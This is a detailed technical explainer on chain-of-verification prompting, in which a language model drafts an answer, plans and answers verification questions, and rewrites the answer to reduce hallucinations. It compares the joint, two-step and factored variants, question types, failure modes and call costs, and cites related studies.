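# Chain-of-verification prompting for reducing language-model hallucination

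## The problem and the four-step method

Chain-of-verification (CoVe) is a prompting method in which a large language model fact-checks its own answer and then rewrites it. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. A prompting method changes only the text given to the model, not the model itself. Dhuliawala, Komeili and five colleagues (2023) introduced CoVe in September 2023 in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. All seven worked at Meta AI, and Dhuliawala was also at ETH Zürich. A conference version followed in August 2024 (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2024). Unrelated systems share the acronym.

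Chain-of-verification prompting aims to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but factually wrong statements by a language model. In a famous example from February 2023, Google published a demonstration in which its new chatbot, Bard, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first photographs of a planet outside the solar system. *Hallucinations de l'IA*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, points out that a different telescope had taken such photographs in 2004. It also objects to the word "hallucination", a medical term that suggests a mind seeing things. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model when the prediction is wrong. This step does not separately check whether a sentence is true.

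### Rare facts and long answers

Models learn many facts this way, and larger models learn more. They do worst on facts that appear rarely in the training text. Dhuliawala and colleagues note that in those cases the model typically gives a similar but wrong answer, such as a real person or place of the right kind, so these errors are hard to spot by reading.

Two benchmarks from 2026 fit the pattern. *FactNet* (2026) tested models on 2,000 simple factual questions without giving them supporting documents. GPT-4o, now an old model, wrongly answered 22% of the questions it attempted in one tier of languages, 36% in another and 44% in the worst. *HalluHard* (2026) found fewer hallucinations in Python than in any other programming language it tested, and presents this as tentative evidence that models tend to go wrong on niche knowledge.

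Long answers are more likely to contain errors, partly because each added claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with twenty claims would be free of error only about 36% of the time. The other reason is exposure bias. During training the model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, so an early mistake can lead to errors in later sentences. *HalluHard* shows something like this across the turns of a conversation. Of 166 incorrect references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first replies to research questions, 34 (about 20%) appeared again later. For GPT-5 the share was only 5%, so the size of the effect varies a good deal between models.

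Current models still often get hard questions wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and an abstention scores zero. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, which means that at most about 21% of its answers were wrong, if it never abstained. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, reports on its page *All evaluations*, as of September 2026, that Fable 5.1 gets 67% right for a net score of 43, which leaves 24% wrong. The two runs used different questions, since Anthropic used only the public portion of the set. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to get right, so Fable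 5.1's rate is nearly three quarters, even though only 24% of its answers overall were wrong.

Even so, factual errors are becoming less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI chose those conversations because they tend to produce errors, so they are weak evidence of how often Astra is wrong in ordinary use.

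### Terms and measures

A model's **context** is the text it takes as input when it produces its next words. When a model has written five sentences of a biography, its context holds the user's request, any instructions, and those five sentences. This matters for CoVe because a model checking a claim that is still in its context may simply repeat it.

A **few-shot prompt** shows the model a few worked examples of a task before the real one. For biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues gave the model three requests, each followed by a finished biography, and then a fourth request for the model to answer by continuing the pattern. A prompt without examples is "zero-shot".

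In **closed-book** answering, the model has no documents or search tool and must rely on what it learned in training. One of the paper's test questions is who invented the first printing press and in what year, and the expected answer is Johannes Gutenberg, 1450. The same question would be open-book, and much easier, if the context included an encyclopedia article.

The remaining terms measure how good an answer is. Suppose someone asks a model to name the eight planets of the solar system, and it replies Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars and Pluto.

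- **Precision** is the share of the stated items that are correct: 4 of 5, or 0.80.
- **Recall** is the share of the correct items that the answer states: 4 of 8, or 0.50.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to about 0.62.

Removing Pluto raises precision to 1.00 and leaves recall unchanged. But a model that named only Earth would also have perfect precision, with recall of 0.125 and F1 of about 0.22. Any method that removes doubtful claims can look good on precision alone, so it's worth checking how many correct claims it also removed.

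### The four steps

CoVe runs as follows.

1. **Draft.** The model answers the user's question in the ordinary way, with no special tricks.
2. **Plan questions.** With the user's question and the draft in its context, the model writes a list of verification questions, short questions that each test a fact in the draft.
3. **Answer them.** The model answers the verification questions, and a comparison with the draft brings out any disagreement.
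4. **Rewrite.** With the draft and the verification results in its context, the model writes the final answer.

The same model performs all four steps under different prompts. Dhuliawala and colleagues deliberately left out search engines and other tools, although they expected retrieval to help. Most of their variations concern the third step, in which the model answers the verification questions. It may answer them in the prompt that contains the draft, together in a new prompt, or each in a separate prompt.

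The paper's example starts with a request to name some politicians who were born in New York. The model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. In the second step, the model writes a question for each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" In the third, it answers that Clinton was born in Chicago, Trump in Queens, New York City, and Bloomberg in Boston. In the fourth, it rewrites the list without Clinton and Bloomberg, keeping Trump and listing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez next.

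The mistakes are typical. Clinton represented New York in the Senate and Bloomberg was mayor of the city, so both names appear near "politician" and "New York" in any large body of text. The model got only their birthplaces wrong. The same model that listed Clinton as a native New Yorker also gave her birthplace correctly as Chicago.

The faulty list came from ChatGPT, in an exchange that Dhuliawala and colleagues reproduce. When they reworded the request, ChatGPT gave a slightly different list that still included Clinton and Bloomberg. It did better on short questions about individual people. This hand-picked case doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it does suggest that the format of the question mattered more than its wording.

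### The assumption underneath

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, uses the term "factual instability" for a model's tendency to get a fact right or wrong depending on how the question is asked. This is a defect for most users, but CoVe tries to exploit it. The method assumes that a model can correctly answer a narrow question about a fact it got wrong in a longer answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that this was true often enough in their own tests for the method to work. They also assume that the model can write sensible questions and use the answers properly, which is a safer assumption.

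A made-up example shows how much the method depends on the assumption. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the model deletes every claim that its verification answer contradicts. Suppose also that 80% of the verification answers are right for both kinds of claim, and that a wrong answer about a wrong claim repeats the draft's error. The model then keeps 48 of the right claims and 8 of the wrong ones. Precision rises from 0.60 to about 0.86, but the model also deletes 12 correct claims.

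Now let the model do just as well on the claims it had right, but expose only 20% of those it had wrong, because it never learned those facts in the first place. Then 48 right claims and 32 wrong ones survive. Precision is 0.60, exactly where it started, and the 12 correct claims are still gone. In general, if the checks confirm a share *a* of the right claims and expose a share *b* of the wrong ones, deletion raises precision only when *a* + *b* is greater than 1. So a high average accuracy on verification questions isn't enough. The model has to do tolerably well on the very facts that tripped it up before. (A real CoVe run can also replace a wrong fact with the right one, which deletion alone cannot do.)

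Rare facts are an obvious concern, since a model that never learned a fact can't recall it by asking itself a shorter question. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the model's overall capabilities limit the improvement. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that, without outside data, CoVe may confirm wrong answers in engineering, where answers depend on detailed and often updated information.

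### Earlier methods of self-checking

Few of CoVe's individual parts were new, and Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge the work they drew on. Some earlier work on hallucination changed how models were trained, and some gave them search tools or documents. CoVe belongs to a group of methods that leave the model unchanged and process its output.

The approach of drafting an answer and then revising it comes from work on self-critique, such as *Self-Refine* by Madaan and colleagues (2023), in which a model comments on its own answer and then uses the comments to improve it. CoVe keeps that outline but replaces the general comments with questions that have definite answers, such as "Where was Michael Bloomberg born?" A general question like "Is this list accurate?" leaves the model more room to approve its own answer.

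*SelfCheckGPT*, by Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), draws several answers from a model and looks for disagreements between them. The idea is that a well-learned fact tends to come out the same each time, while an invented detail tends to change. Checking for disagreement remains a common way to decide when a model should decline to answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) tested it on trivia questions with models of 2 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that abstaining on disagreement cut hallucinated answers but also made the models, especially the smaller ones, abstain unnecessarily. CoVe also treats inconsistency as a warning sign, but it asks the model a different, narrower question instead of repeating the original one. It may therefore catch errors that the model makes every time, such as the ones ChatGPT made about Clinton and Bloomberg in both versions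 of the list.

CoVe's questioning has a precedent in *LM vs LM* (Cohen et al., 2023), where one language model cross-examines another over several rounds to check whether its claims are consistent. CoVe instead uses a single model, which writes its questions in advance from the draft and answers them itself, without the back-and-forth.

At about the same time, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) were studying a different problem, how faithfully a model's stated reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer. They had the model split a question into subquestions and answer these separately, which is called factored decomposition. Dhuliawala and colleagues borrowed the term "factored" for their most thorough version of the third step, which similarly has the model answer each verification question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft.

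## Drafting the answer and planning the questions

The first step is ordinary text generation, with no checking. Dhuliawala and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next fragment of text, so the same prompt should give the same draft every time. Llama 65B, the model in their main tests, was not trained to follow instructions, so the prompt included three worked examples to show it what kind of answer to give. These examples also largely determined the answer's length.

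The draft is both the text to be checked and the baseline in the experiments. The researchers scored the draft and the final answer, and attributed the difference to verification. The comparison is fairly well controlled because the same model wrote both texts, though the CoVe prompts also included examples of verification questions and corrected answers, which the model did not see when it wrote the baseline.

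### The planning prompt

For biographies, the prompt for the second step also began with three worked examples. Each had a request for a biography, a passage about the person, and a list that paired facts from the passage with questions to test them. The new request and a passage from the model's draft followed, and the model wrote the same kind of list for that passage.

If a draft states that the United States and Mexico fought the Mexican-American War between 1846 and 1848, the model first picks out a fact, such as the dates. It then writes a question to test that fact. The paper's example is "When did the Mexican American war start and end?" The question has to name the war, but it leaves out both dates. If the draft had wrongly given 1845 as the first year, the same question would still work, and an answer of 1846 would reveal the mistake. The draft's claim about who fought the war would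 need its own question, though the war's name suggests the answer.

The model can phrase its questions in any way and need not follow the draft's wording. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected that a model good at following instructions could plan the questions without worked examples.

"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" splits each biography into passages, such as single sentences, and plans questions for one passage at a time. It does this only because whole biographies made the prompt too long for the model's context, and the paper's other tasks did not need splitting. Current models accept much longer texts. Splitting may still help a model attend to every sentence, but it also keeps the model from seeing the rest of the draft. If a passage says only that someone "moved there two years later", the model can't tell where "there" is or which year to count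 from, and it may write a question that nobody could answer.

### Open, yes/no and templated questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared three kinds of verification question on the Wiki-Category lists, a set of 55 requests for items such as orchids endemic to Vietnam. Open questions ask for the fact itself, while yes/no questions state the fact and ask whether it is true. Templated questions use a fixed yes/no sentence for every item on the list instead of the model's own wording. The researchers tried each kind in the joint variant, where the model answers with the draft in its context, and in the factored variant, where it answers without the draft.

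| Kind of question | Example for an orchid X | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templated | Does X answer the question? | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Yes/no, written by the model | Is X endemic to Vietnam? (constructed) | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Open, written by the model | Where does X grow wild? (constructed) | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The drafts alone had a precision of 0.12. In the factored variant, precision rose by 0.03 when the model worded its own yes/no questions instead of using the template, and by another 0.03 when it asked open questions. These differences are small, since the final lists in the best run had about two items each, or roughly 112 in total, which makes 0.03 three or four items. The result favours open questions, but it would be weak evidence on its own because it comes from one old model.

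Open questions made no difference in the joint variant, likely because the draft still puts the fact in the model's context even when the question leaves it out.

The researchers expected templates to do even worse on long answers, where the claims are more varied, but did not test this. One template can cover a list whose items all make the same kind of claim, but no single template would fit a biography, which mixes birthplaces, jobs, dates and prizes.

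### Why yes/no questions do worse

When the researchers asked ChatGPT when the Japanese politician Fumio Kishida was born, it gave the right date, 29 July 1957. But when they asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957, it said yes. It also said yes when they asked whether John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then correctly placed his birth at a hospital in Washington, D.C., in the next sentence.

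Replies like this last one are common enough that researchers study them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which examines how models respond to factual errors, showed participants replies in which a model first affirms a false statement and then pushes back only indirectly. Such replies are a nuisance for CoVe because they support both the draft's version and the correct one.

A yes/no question contains the claimed answer, so the model can confirm it without recalling anything. A model that guesses yes or no at random will also confirm a false birthplace half the time, whereas a randomly guessed city will rarely match the one in the draft. Real guesses are not random, though, and the association that produced the wrong city in the draft may well produce it again. Finally, a bare "no" shows that a date is wrong but doesn't supply the right one, which the model needs to rewrite the answer.

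Police interviewers have similar reasons for preferring open questions. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, cite advice to have witnesses describe what a suspect was holding rather than ask them whether the suspect had a gun in the right hand. They applied this idea to detecting invented book and article titles. They had each of six models produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics and used a web search to check which ones existed. They then asked the model about a title either directly, by asking ten times whether it was real, or indirectly, by asking three times who wrote it. Answers that named different authors suggested that the title was invented.

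The indirect question worked better than direct ones for ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. For GPT-4 they scored about the same, with 0.878 for the indirect question and 0.887 for the best direct one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining both kinds worked best for every model. Agrawal and colleagues compared a model's answers with each other, while CoVe compares one answer with the draft, so the results don't apply exactly to CoVe. But they suggest that the advantage of open questions depends on the model and may shrink as models improve.

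Later evidence suggests that language models have no general tendency to agree, despite the examples of Kishida and Kennedy. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then in yes/no form. In English, the yes/no form increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Most of the models also leaned towards "no" when Braun asked whether they disagreed, so the bias seemed to be towards the word itself. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The models were given the relevant text, so the task differed from recalling a birthplace. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models and found that adding "right?" to a question made them about 7 percentage points less likely to answer yes, on average.

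If a model always answers "yes" to verification questions, it confirms every claim, right or wrong, so CoVe deletes nothing and precision doesn't change. Always answering "no" would be no better, because CoVe would then delete the entire draft. In both cases, the answer depends on the form of the question and carries no information about the fact.

Having the model work out the answer before it gives a verdict seems to help. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 could judge proposed answers to maths problems. Its accuracy was about 76% when it had to reply "true" or "false" but 49%, no better than chance, with "yes" or "no". When the prompt told it to solve the problem first, accuracy was about 80% with either pair of words. An open verification question similarly requires the model to produce the fact before anything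 is compared with it.

Open questions have a drawback, however, because recalling a fact can be harder than recognising it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts they had demonstrably stored, asking about them in both directions. For instance, a question about where a person was born can be reversed to ask who was born in a place. The models failed more often on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but the gap was much smaller in multiple choice, where nine of the models did better on the reversed questions.

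This may help explain why CoVe works on lists. A request for politicians born in New York gives the model a place and asks for people, while a question about Hillary Clinton's birthplace gives it a person and asks for a place, which is the order biographies usually follow. It also suggests that offering several plausible answers might sometimes work better than asking a fully open question, provided the wording doesn't reveal which answer came from the draft.

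### How planning fails

The model can write well-formed questions that still miss the errors in its draft. Planning can fail in at least four ways, illustrated below with made-up examples about Marie Curie. Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Henri Becquerel and her husband, Pierre, and won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry alone.

An error can remain in the answer if the model plans no question about it. In a constructed example, the draft states that Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won her second Nobel Prize in 1912. The model asks only where and when she was born. Its answers match the draft, so the wrong year for the prize remains uncorrected.

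The larger these gaps are, the more they weaken the method. In the earlier made-up draft with 60 right claims and 40 wrong ones, checks that were 80% accurate raised precision to about 0.86. If only half of the claims of each kind get a question, 54 right claims and 24 wrong ones remain, and precision is about 0.69. The gaps do less damage if the model tends to ask about the claims most likely to be wrong, and more if it asks mainly about the ones it knows well.

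Finding errors was also the main difficulty for Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*. Their system checked models' chemical claims against databases and gave the model the correct value when a check failed. Models corrected 80–97% of the wrong claims that the system flagged, but the system flagged between 19% and 94% of wrong claims, depending on the type of claim. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its molecular formulas wrong, and the system caught almost none of these errors because it could not read the subscript characters in the formulas.

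Polat and colleagues, whose main tests used four models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, also tried CoVe with questions that the models planned themselves. This did not fix any of the types of error they studied. Poor questions may not be the reason, since the models may never have learned the formulas.

**A verification question can repeat the draft's error.** Suppose the draft contains the false claim that Marie Curie shared the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with her husband, who had died in 1906. The model then generates the question "For what work did Marie and Pierre Curie share the 1911 Nobel Prize?" Although this question is open, it presupposes the false claim, so the model can answer that they won for discovering radium and polonium, and the draft appears to pass. "Who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" would have tested the claim.

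This failure is particularly awkward for the factored variant, because the question carries the error into a prompt meant to exclude the draft. Agrawal and colleagues found an example in GPT-4, which invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When they asked three times who had written it, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman each time, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Asking who wrote the invented book presupposed that it existed, and the consistent answers made it look real.

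More recent models still often accept false assumptions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into requests of five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that supports the claim. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims on average, and 37–70% when the request was most forceful. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11%. The lower range of failures is the better guide for verification questions, which are much milder than a demand for an article. Stronger models have also appeared since these tests in December 2025.

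**The question tests the wrong detail.** In a constructed example, a draft claims that Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes. The model asks how many she won and correctly answers two. This agrees with the draft but doesn't check whether she is the only one. The claim is false because Linus Pauling also won two.

The model can also make the opposite mistake and see a contradiction between a correct answer and a correct draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues give an example, apparently by accident. Their imagined draft says that the United States annexed Texas in 1845, and a question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, and they write that the model should detect an inconsistency. But secession and annexation were separate events, and both dates are right. A model that followed this example could delete a true statement.

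Polat and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale when they checked band gaps, which affect how well a material conducts electricity. Their database held calculated values, which tend to be lower than the measured values the models usually gave. A simple comparison flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct.

**The planned questions don't check for missing facts.** In a last constructed example, a user asks which Nobel Prizes Curie won, and the draft mentions only the one for physics. The model writes a question about when she won the physics prize, answers 1903, and leaves the draft as it is. The planning prompt pairs questions with facts in the draft, so no question covers a missing fact. Precision would not reveal the omission either, since everything in the answer is true. The model could write a question about which prizes Curie won in total, but that would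 repeat the user's question.

Prompting a model to look for omissions can help it find them, but it can also increase false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in written reasoning about images and tested whether six models could find them. Omissions were the hardest kind to detect. Detection rose from 31% with a general prompt to 79% with one based on a list of error types, and both prompts produced false alarms on 20% of the flawless examples. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. In CoVe, a false alarm could lead the model to add a claim that the draft was right to leave out.

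An expert in the subject can also help plan the verification questions, since they may know which details models tend to get wrong or leave out. *Agent-based Learning of Materials Datasets from Scientific Literature* (2023) describes a language-model research assistant for materials science that lets users customise the questions in its version of CoVe. The assistant occasionally skipped the verification step, however, and its developers could not explain why.

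## The joint, two-step and factored ways of answering the questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried three methods, which they call joint, two-step and factored, for answering the verification questions the model has planned. The methods differ in what the model has in its context when it writes an answer.

A program can control whether a language model has the draft when it answers the questions, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A call is a single use of the model, in which the program sends a prompt and gets text back. If the prompt leaves out the draft, the model can't use it, even if the model wrote it a moment earlier.

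### What each prompt contains

In the joint variant, the model plans and answers the questions in one call. The prompt contains the user's request and the draft, and the model continues it with questions and answers. Every answer therefore comes after the request, the draft, and any questions and answers already written. The worked examples in the prompt put the answers "immediately after the questions", which could mean a block of questions followed by a block of answers, or each answer directly after its own question. In the second layout, the model writes its first answers before the later questions.

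In the two-step variant, the model plans the questions and answers them in separate calls. The planning prompt contains the request and the draft, and the model returns a list of questions. A program then puts that list, without the draft, into a new prompt. When the model writes its fourth answer, its context holds all the questions and the first three answers.

In the **factored variant**, the model plans the questions as in the two-step variant, but the program sends each question in a separate prompt. The model therefore answers each one without the draft, the other questions or their answers in its context.

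In the original experiments, the prompts also contained worked examples. The answering prompt for biographies had three short questions with their answers, followed by the new question. These examples were the same for every question, so they contained no information about the draft.

| Variant | Draft in context during planning | Draft in context during answering | Other questions in context during answering | Earlier answers in context during answering |
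|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-step | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Factored | Yes | No | No | No |

In the pseudocode below, each `model(...)` is one call, and the brackets hold everything in the prompt apart from instructions and worked examples.

```
draft = model(request)

if joint:
    questions, answers = model(request, draft)

if two-step:
    questions = model(request, draft)
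    answers   = model(questions)

if factored:
    questions = model(request, draft)
    for each question q in questions:
        answers[q] = model(q)

final = model(draft, questions, answers)
```

All three variants end with the same step, in which the model is given the draft again to rewrite. In a fourth version, factor+revise, the model answers the questions as in the factored variant, then compares each answer with the draft in a separate call.

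### Planning always uses the draft

The first column of the table is easy to get wrong. In the factored variant, only the answering is independent. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares this variant with its own method of correcting a model's reasoning, and its appendix wrongly describes the variant as having "both planning and answering done independently". The paper's prompts are correct, however. The planning prompt contains the problem and the model's solution, while the answering prompt contains a single question and an instruction to answer it carefully and precisely.

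Someone who built the method from the description alone would have trouble generating useful verification questions. Planning is meant to produce questions that test the draft's claims. If the model had only the request for politicians born in New York, it couldn't know that the draft names Michael Bloomberg, and would have no particular reason to ask where he was born.

The same appendix says that in the two-step variant the model answers the questions "independently". The answers are independent of the draft, but the model still answers the questions together, with its earlier answers in context. The original paper's abstract may have added to the confusion by presenting independent answering as part of CoVe in general, although the joint variant doesn't have it.

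Even in the factored variant, "independent" only means that the contexts are separate. The same model writes the draft and the answers, so a factual error learned in training can appear in both.

### A list of three names

The list of politicians from New York shows what the model could copy in each variant. Suppose the draft opens by saying that the politicians it lists were born in New York, then names Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. Only Trump was born there. The model plans one open question about each person's birthplace.

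The table shows which statements about birthplaces are already in the context when the model writes each answer.

| Answer about | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | The draft's claim | None | None |
| Trump | The draft's claim, the answer about Clinton | The answer about Clinton | None |
| Bloomberg | The draft's claim, the answers about Clinton and Trump | The answers about Clinton and Trump | None |

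In the joint variant, the model can copy the draft's mistake in any of its answers. When it answers the question about Clinton, the context already includes the draft, which lists her among people born in New York. If the model answers "New York", that wrong answer also joins the context and can influence its answer about Bloomberg. If it then makes the same mistake for him, both answers match the draft and both names stay on the list. The model may still answer correctly even with the draft in its context.

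In the two-step variant, the prompt contains three questions and no statement about New York, so the model can't copy the draft's claim. But earlier answers can still affect later ones. If the model correctly answers that Trump was born in Queens, New York City, the words "New York City" are in its context when it answers the question about Bloomberg, a former mayor of that city. A wrong answer could mislead it in the same way. With ten questions, nine earlier answers could influence the last one. The list of names is also a hint, since all three people have well-known ties to New York.

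In the factored variant, the prompt for the third question asks where Michael Bloomberg was born and contains nothing else about him or the other two people, so the model has no birthplace to copy. It could still answer "New York" from its training, and no arrangement of prompts would prevent that.

The table above applies only to questions that don't assume the draft's claim is true. The earlier question about the prize that Marie and Pierre Curie supposedly shared in 1911 does assume this.

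Dhuliawala and colleagues designed the two-step variant to stop the model from repeating its draft, and the factored variant to also keep the answers from interfering with each other. Both variants leave the draft out of the prompt when the model answers the questions. On the list tasks, both did better than the joint variant, but neither was consistently better than the other.

### Separating the questions

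Unlike the other two variants, the factored variant needs a program to split the planning call's output into individual questions before sending them separately. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as relatively easy, because their worked examples show the model how to write a comma-separated list. Commas are slightly risky, since a question can contain them, as in "Who was mayor of Boston, Massachusetts, in 1990?" Samanta and colleagues instead ask for a numbered list of two to four questions.

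The format for biographies needs more care because it pairs each question with a fact from the draft. The program has to send only the question. If it also sends the fact, the draft's claim is back in the context and the answer is no longer a separate check. This bug would be easy to miss because the output would look normal.

In the factored variant, each question also has to make sense by itself. Suppose the model plans "Who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" and then "Where was she born?" In the two-step variant, the model can work out who "she" is from the previous question and answer, but the factored prompt contains only the second question. That question should instead be "Where was Marie Curie born?"

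This requirement is harder to meet in mathematics. Samanta and colleagues used a planning prompt to elicit questions that check a specific step, calculation or piece of reasoning in the solution. A natural question would be "Is the calculation in step 3 correct?", but the answering prompt contains neither step 3 nor the original problem. The question therefore has to restate the numbers, as in "What is 18 × 1.5?" This checks the multiplication, but not whether multiplying was the right step.

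The factored variant can handle any number of questions because they don't have to fit into one context. This mattered more for Llama 65B than it does for current models.

### Calls and waiting time

If the draft is short enough to handle as a single passage, every variant needs one model call to write it and one to rewrite it.

- The joint variant adds one call for planning and answering, which makes 3.
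- The two-step variant adds one call for planning and one for answering, which makes 4.
- The factored variant adds one call for planning and *n* for answering, which makes *n* + 3.
- Factor+revise adds another *n* calls to compare the answers with the draft, which makes 2*n* + 3.

| Variant | Calls, *n* questions | Calls, 3 questions | Calls, 10 questions | Stages that must run in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
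| Joint | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two-step | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Factored | *n* + 3 | 6 | 13 | 4 |
| Factor+revise | 2*n* + 3 | 9 | 23 | 5 |

These figures are calculated, not measured. The conference version by Dhuliawala and colleagues gives a slightly different count for factor+revise: one call for the draft, one per sentence for planning, and two per fact. For a single passage with one question per fact, that is 2*n* + 2, or 22 calls for ten questions. This is one fewer than in the table because their count doesn't list the final rewrite separately. In one of their prompt templates, the comparison calls return the consistent facts, which a program could then join without using the model again. However, their description of the method includes a final prompt, so the table counts it.

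The last column matters more than the number of calls for someone waiting for an answer. The model must plan the questions before answering them, and it needs the answers before it can rewrite the draft. But no factored answer depends on another, so all *n* answering calls can run at the same time. If every call took two seconds, thirteen calls in a row would take 26 seconds, while running the ten answering calls in parallel would reduce the total to eight seconds, given enough computing capacity. The factored variant might finish before the two-step variant, which has the same number of stages but writes all ten answers one after another in a single call.

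Running calls in parallel saves time but not computation. The model generates about the same amount of text in the two-step and factored variants, since the questions and answers are much the same. It processes more input in the factored variant, because every prompt repeats the instructions and worked examples. Suppose these take up 60 words, and each question and each answer takes ten. For ten questions, the two-step answering prompt has 160 words and the ten factored prompts have 700 in total, while the answers come to 100 words in both cases. The cost of thirteen calls relative to four therefore depends on the lengths of the texts and the provider's rates for input and output, not just on the number of calls.

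Splitting a long draft into passages, as the researchers did with biographies, adds more calls because the model also rewrites each passage separately. With five passages and two questions each, the joint variant takes 11 calls, the two-step variant 16, the factored variant 21 and factor+revise 31. The same ten questions about a single passage would take 3, 4, 13 and 23 calls. Splitting adds eight calls to the joint variant and twelve to the two-step variant, which removes much of their relative advantage. The model can process the passages in parallel, so the number of stages doesn't change.

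Dhuliawala and colleagues found that factor+revise needs an amount of computation comparable to that of other methods that look for inconsistencies. An ordinary answer takes one model call, but under their worst-case formulas and settings, a five-sentence text with ten facts would take 26 with CoVe, 25 with a version of SelfCheckGPT and 46 with ChatProtect, a method that looks for contradictions in a model's output.

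### Doing it by hand

Someone without a program can approximate the factored variant in a chat application by using a separate chat for each question.

1. Ask the original question in one chat and keep the answer as the draft.
2. In the same chat, ask for a list of questions that test the facts in the draft. Ask for open questions that make sense by themselves and don't contain the draft's answers.
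3. Open a new chat for each question and paste in only that question.
4. Return to the first chat, paste in the questions with their answers, and ask for a corrected version.

The user should read the questions before pasting them, since it takes only a moment to fix a vague "she" or remove a date. Some applications also carry saved notes or details of earlier conversations into new chats, and this feature has to be off, or the model may see parts of the draft again. If the application searches the web for the answers, they will probably be more reliable, but the model is then no longer checking its draft from memory alone.

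Asking ten questions the factored way takes ten new chats, which is tedious. Pasting the whole list into one new chat is much quicker and roughly matches the two-step variant. Asking the questions one at a time in the same new chat is similar, except that the model doesn't see later questions while answering earlier ones. In both cases, earlier answers stay in the context. Either approach may be a sensible compromise for a short list of unrelated facts.

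A single chat is still joint even if the user tells the model to answer each question independently, without looking at its earlier answer. The instruction only adds text to the context, so the model still takes the request, the draft and the questions as input when it writes each word. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of self-correction methods, gives a formula for ordinary repeated correction in which each new prompt is the previous prompt plus the model's latest response, so nothing is removed. The instruction may well make the model rely less on the draft, but the user can't tell whether it has. With a new chat that leaves out the draft, the model can't copy it.

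Opening a new chat doesn't by itself make the process factored. A common shortcut is to paste the whole draft into the new chat and ask for mistakes, which removes the earlier conversation but puts every claim in the draft back into the context.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested something close to this shortcut. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 texts (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors, either in the same session, with the full history of how the text was produced, or in a fresh session with only the text and a review prompt. Fresh sessions scored an F1 of 28.6% and same-session reviews 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). For factual errors, the kind that CoVe targets, the fresh sessions found 48% and the same-session reviews 50%. A second review in the same session scored clearly lower than a fresh one,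 with an F1 of 21.7%, so it may be better to avoid repeated reviews in one chat.

These results are shaky. Song first reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions over a single same-session review, but that came from one run of three. Song's revised version leaves out one of the same-session runs because its records could not be verified, and including it would have made the difference significant again. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, notes that the comparison changed both the context and whether the reviewer could see the original request. The experiment also used sessions started by a coding tool, not a chat application.

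Song's reviewers saw the complete text in every condition, so the experiment doesn't measure how a model answers questions without the draft. It does give a reason to doubt that a fresh chat helps much if the user pastes the whole draft into it. For the factored variant, the user has to paste in one question and nothing else.

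## Comparing the answers with the draft and rewriting it

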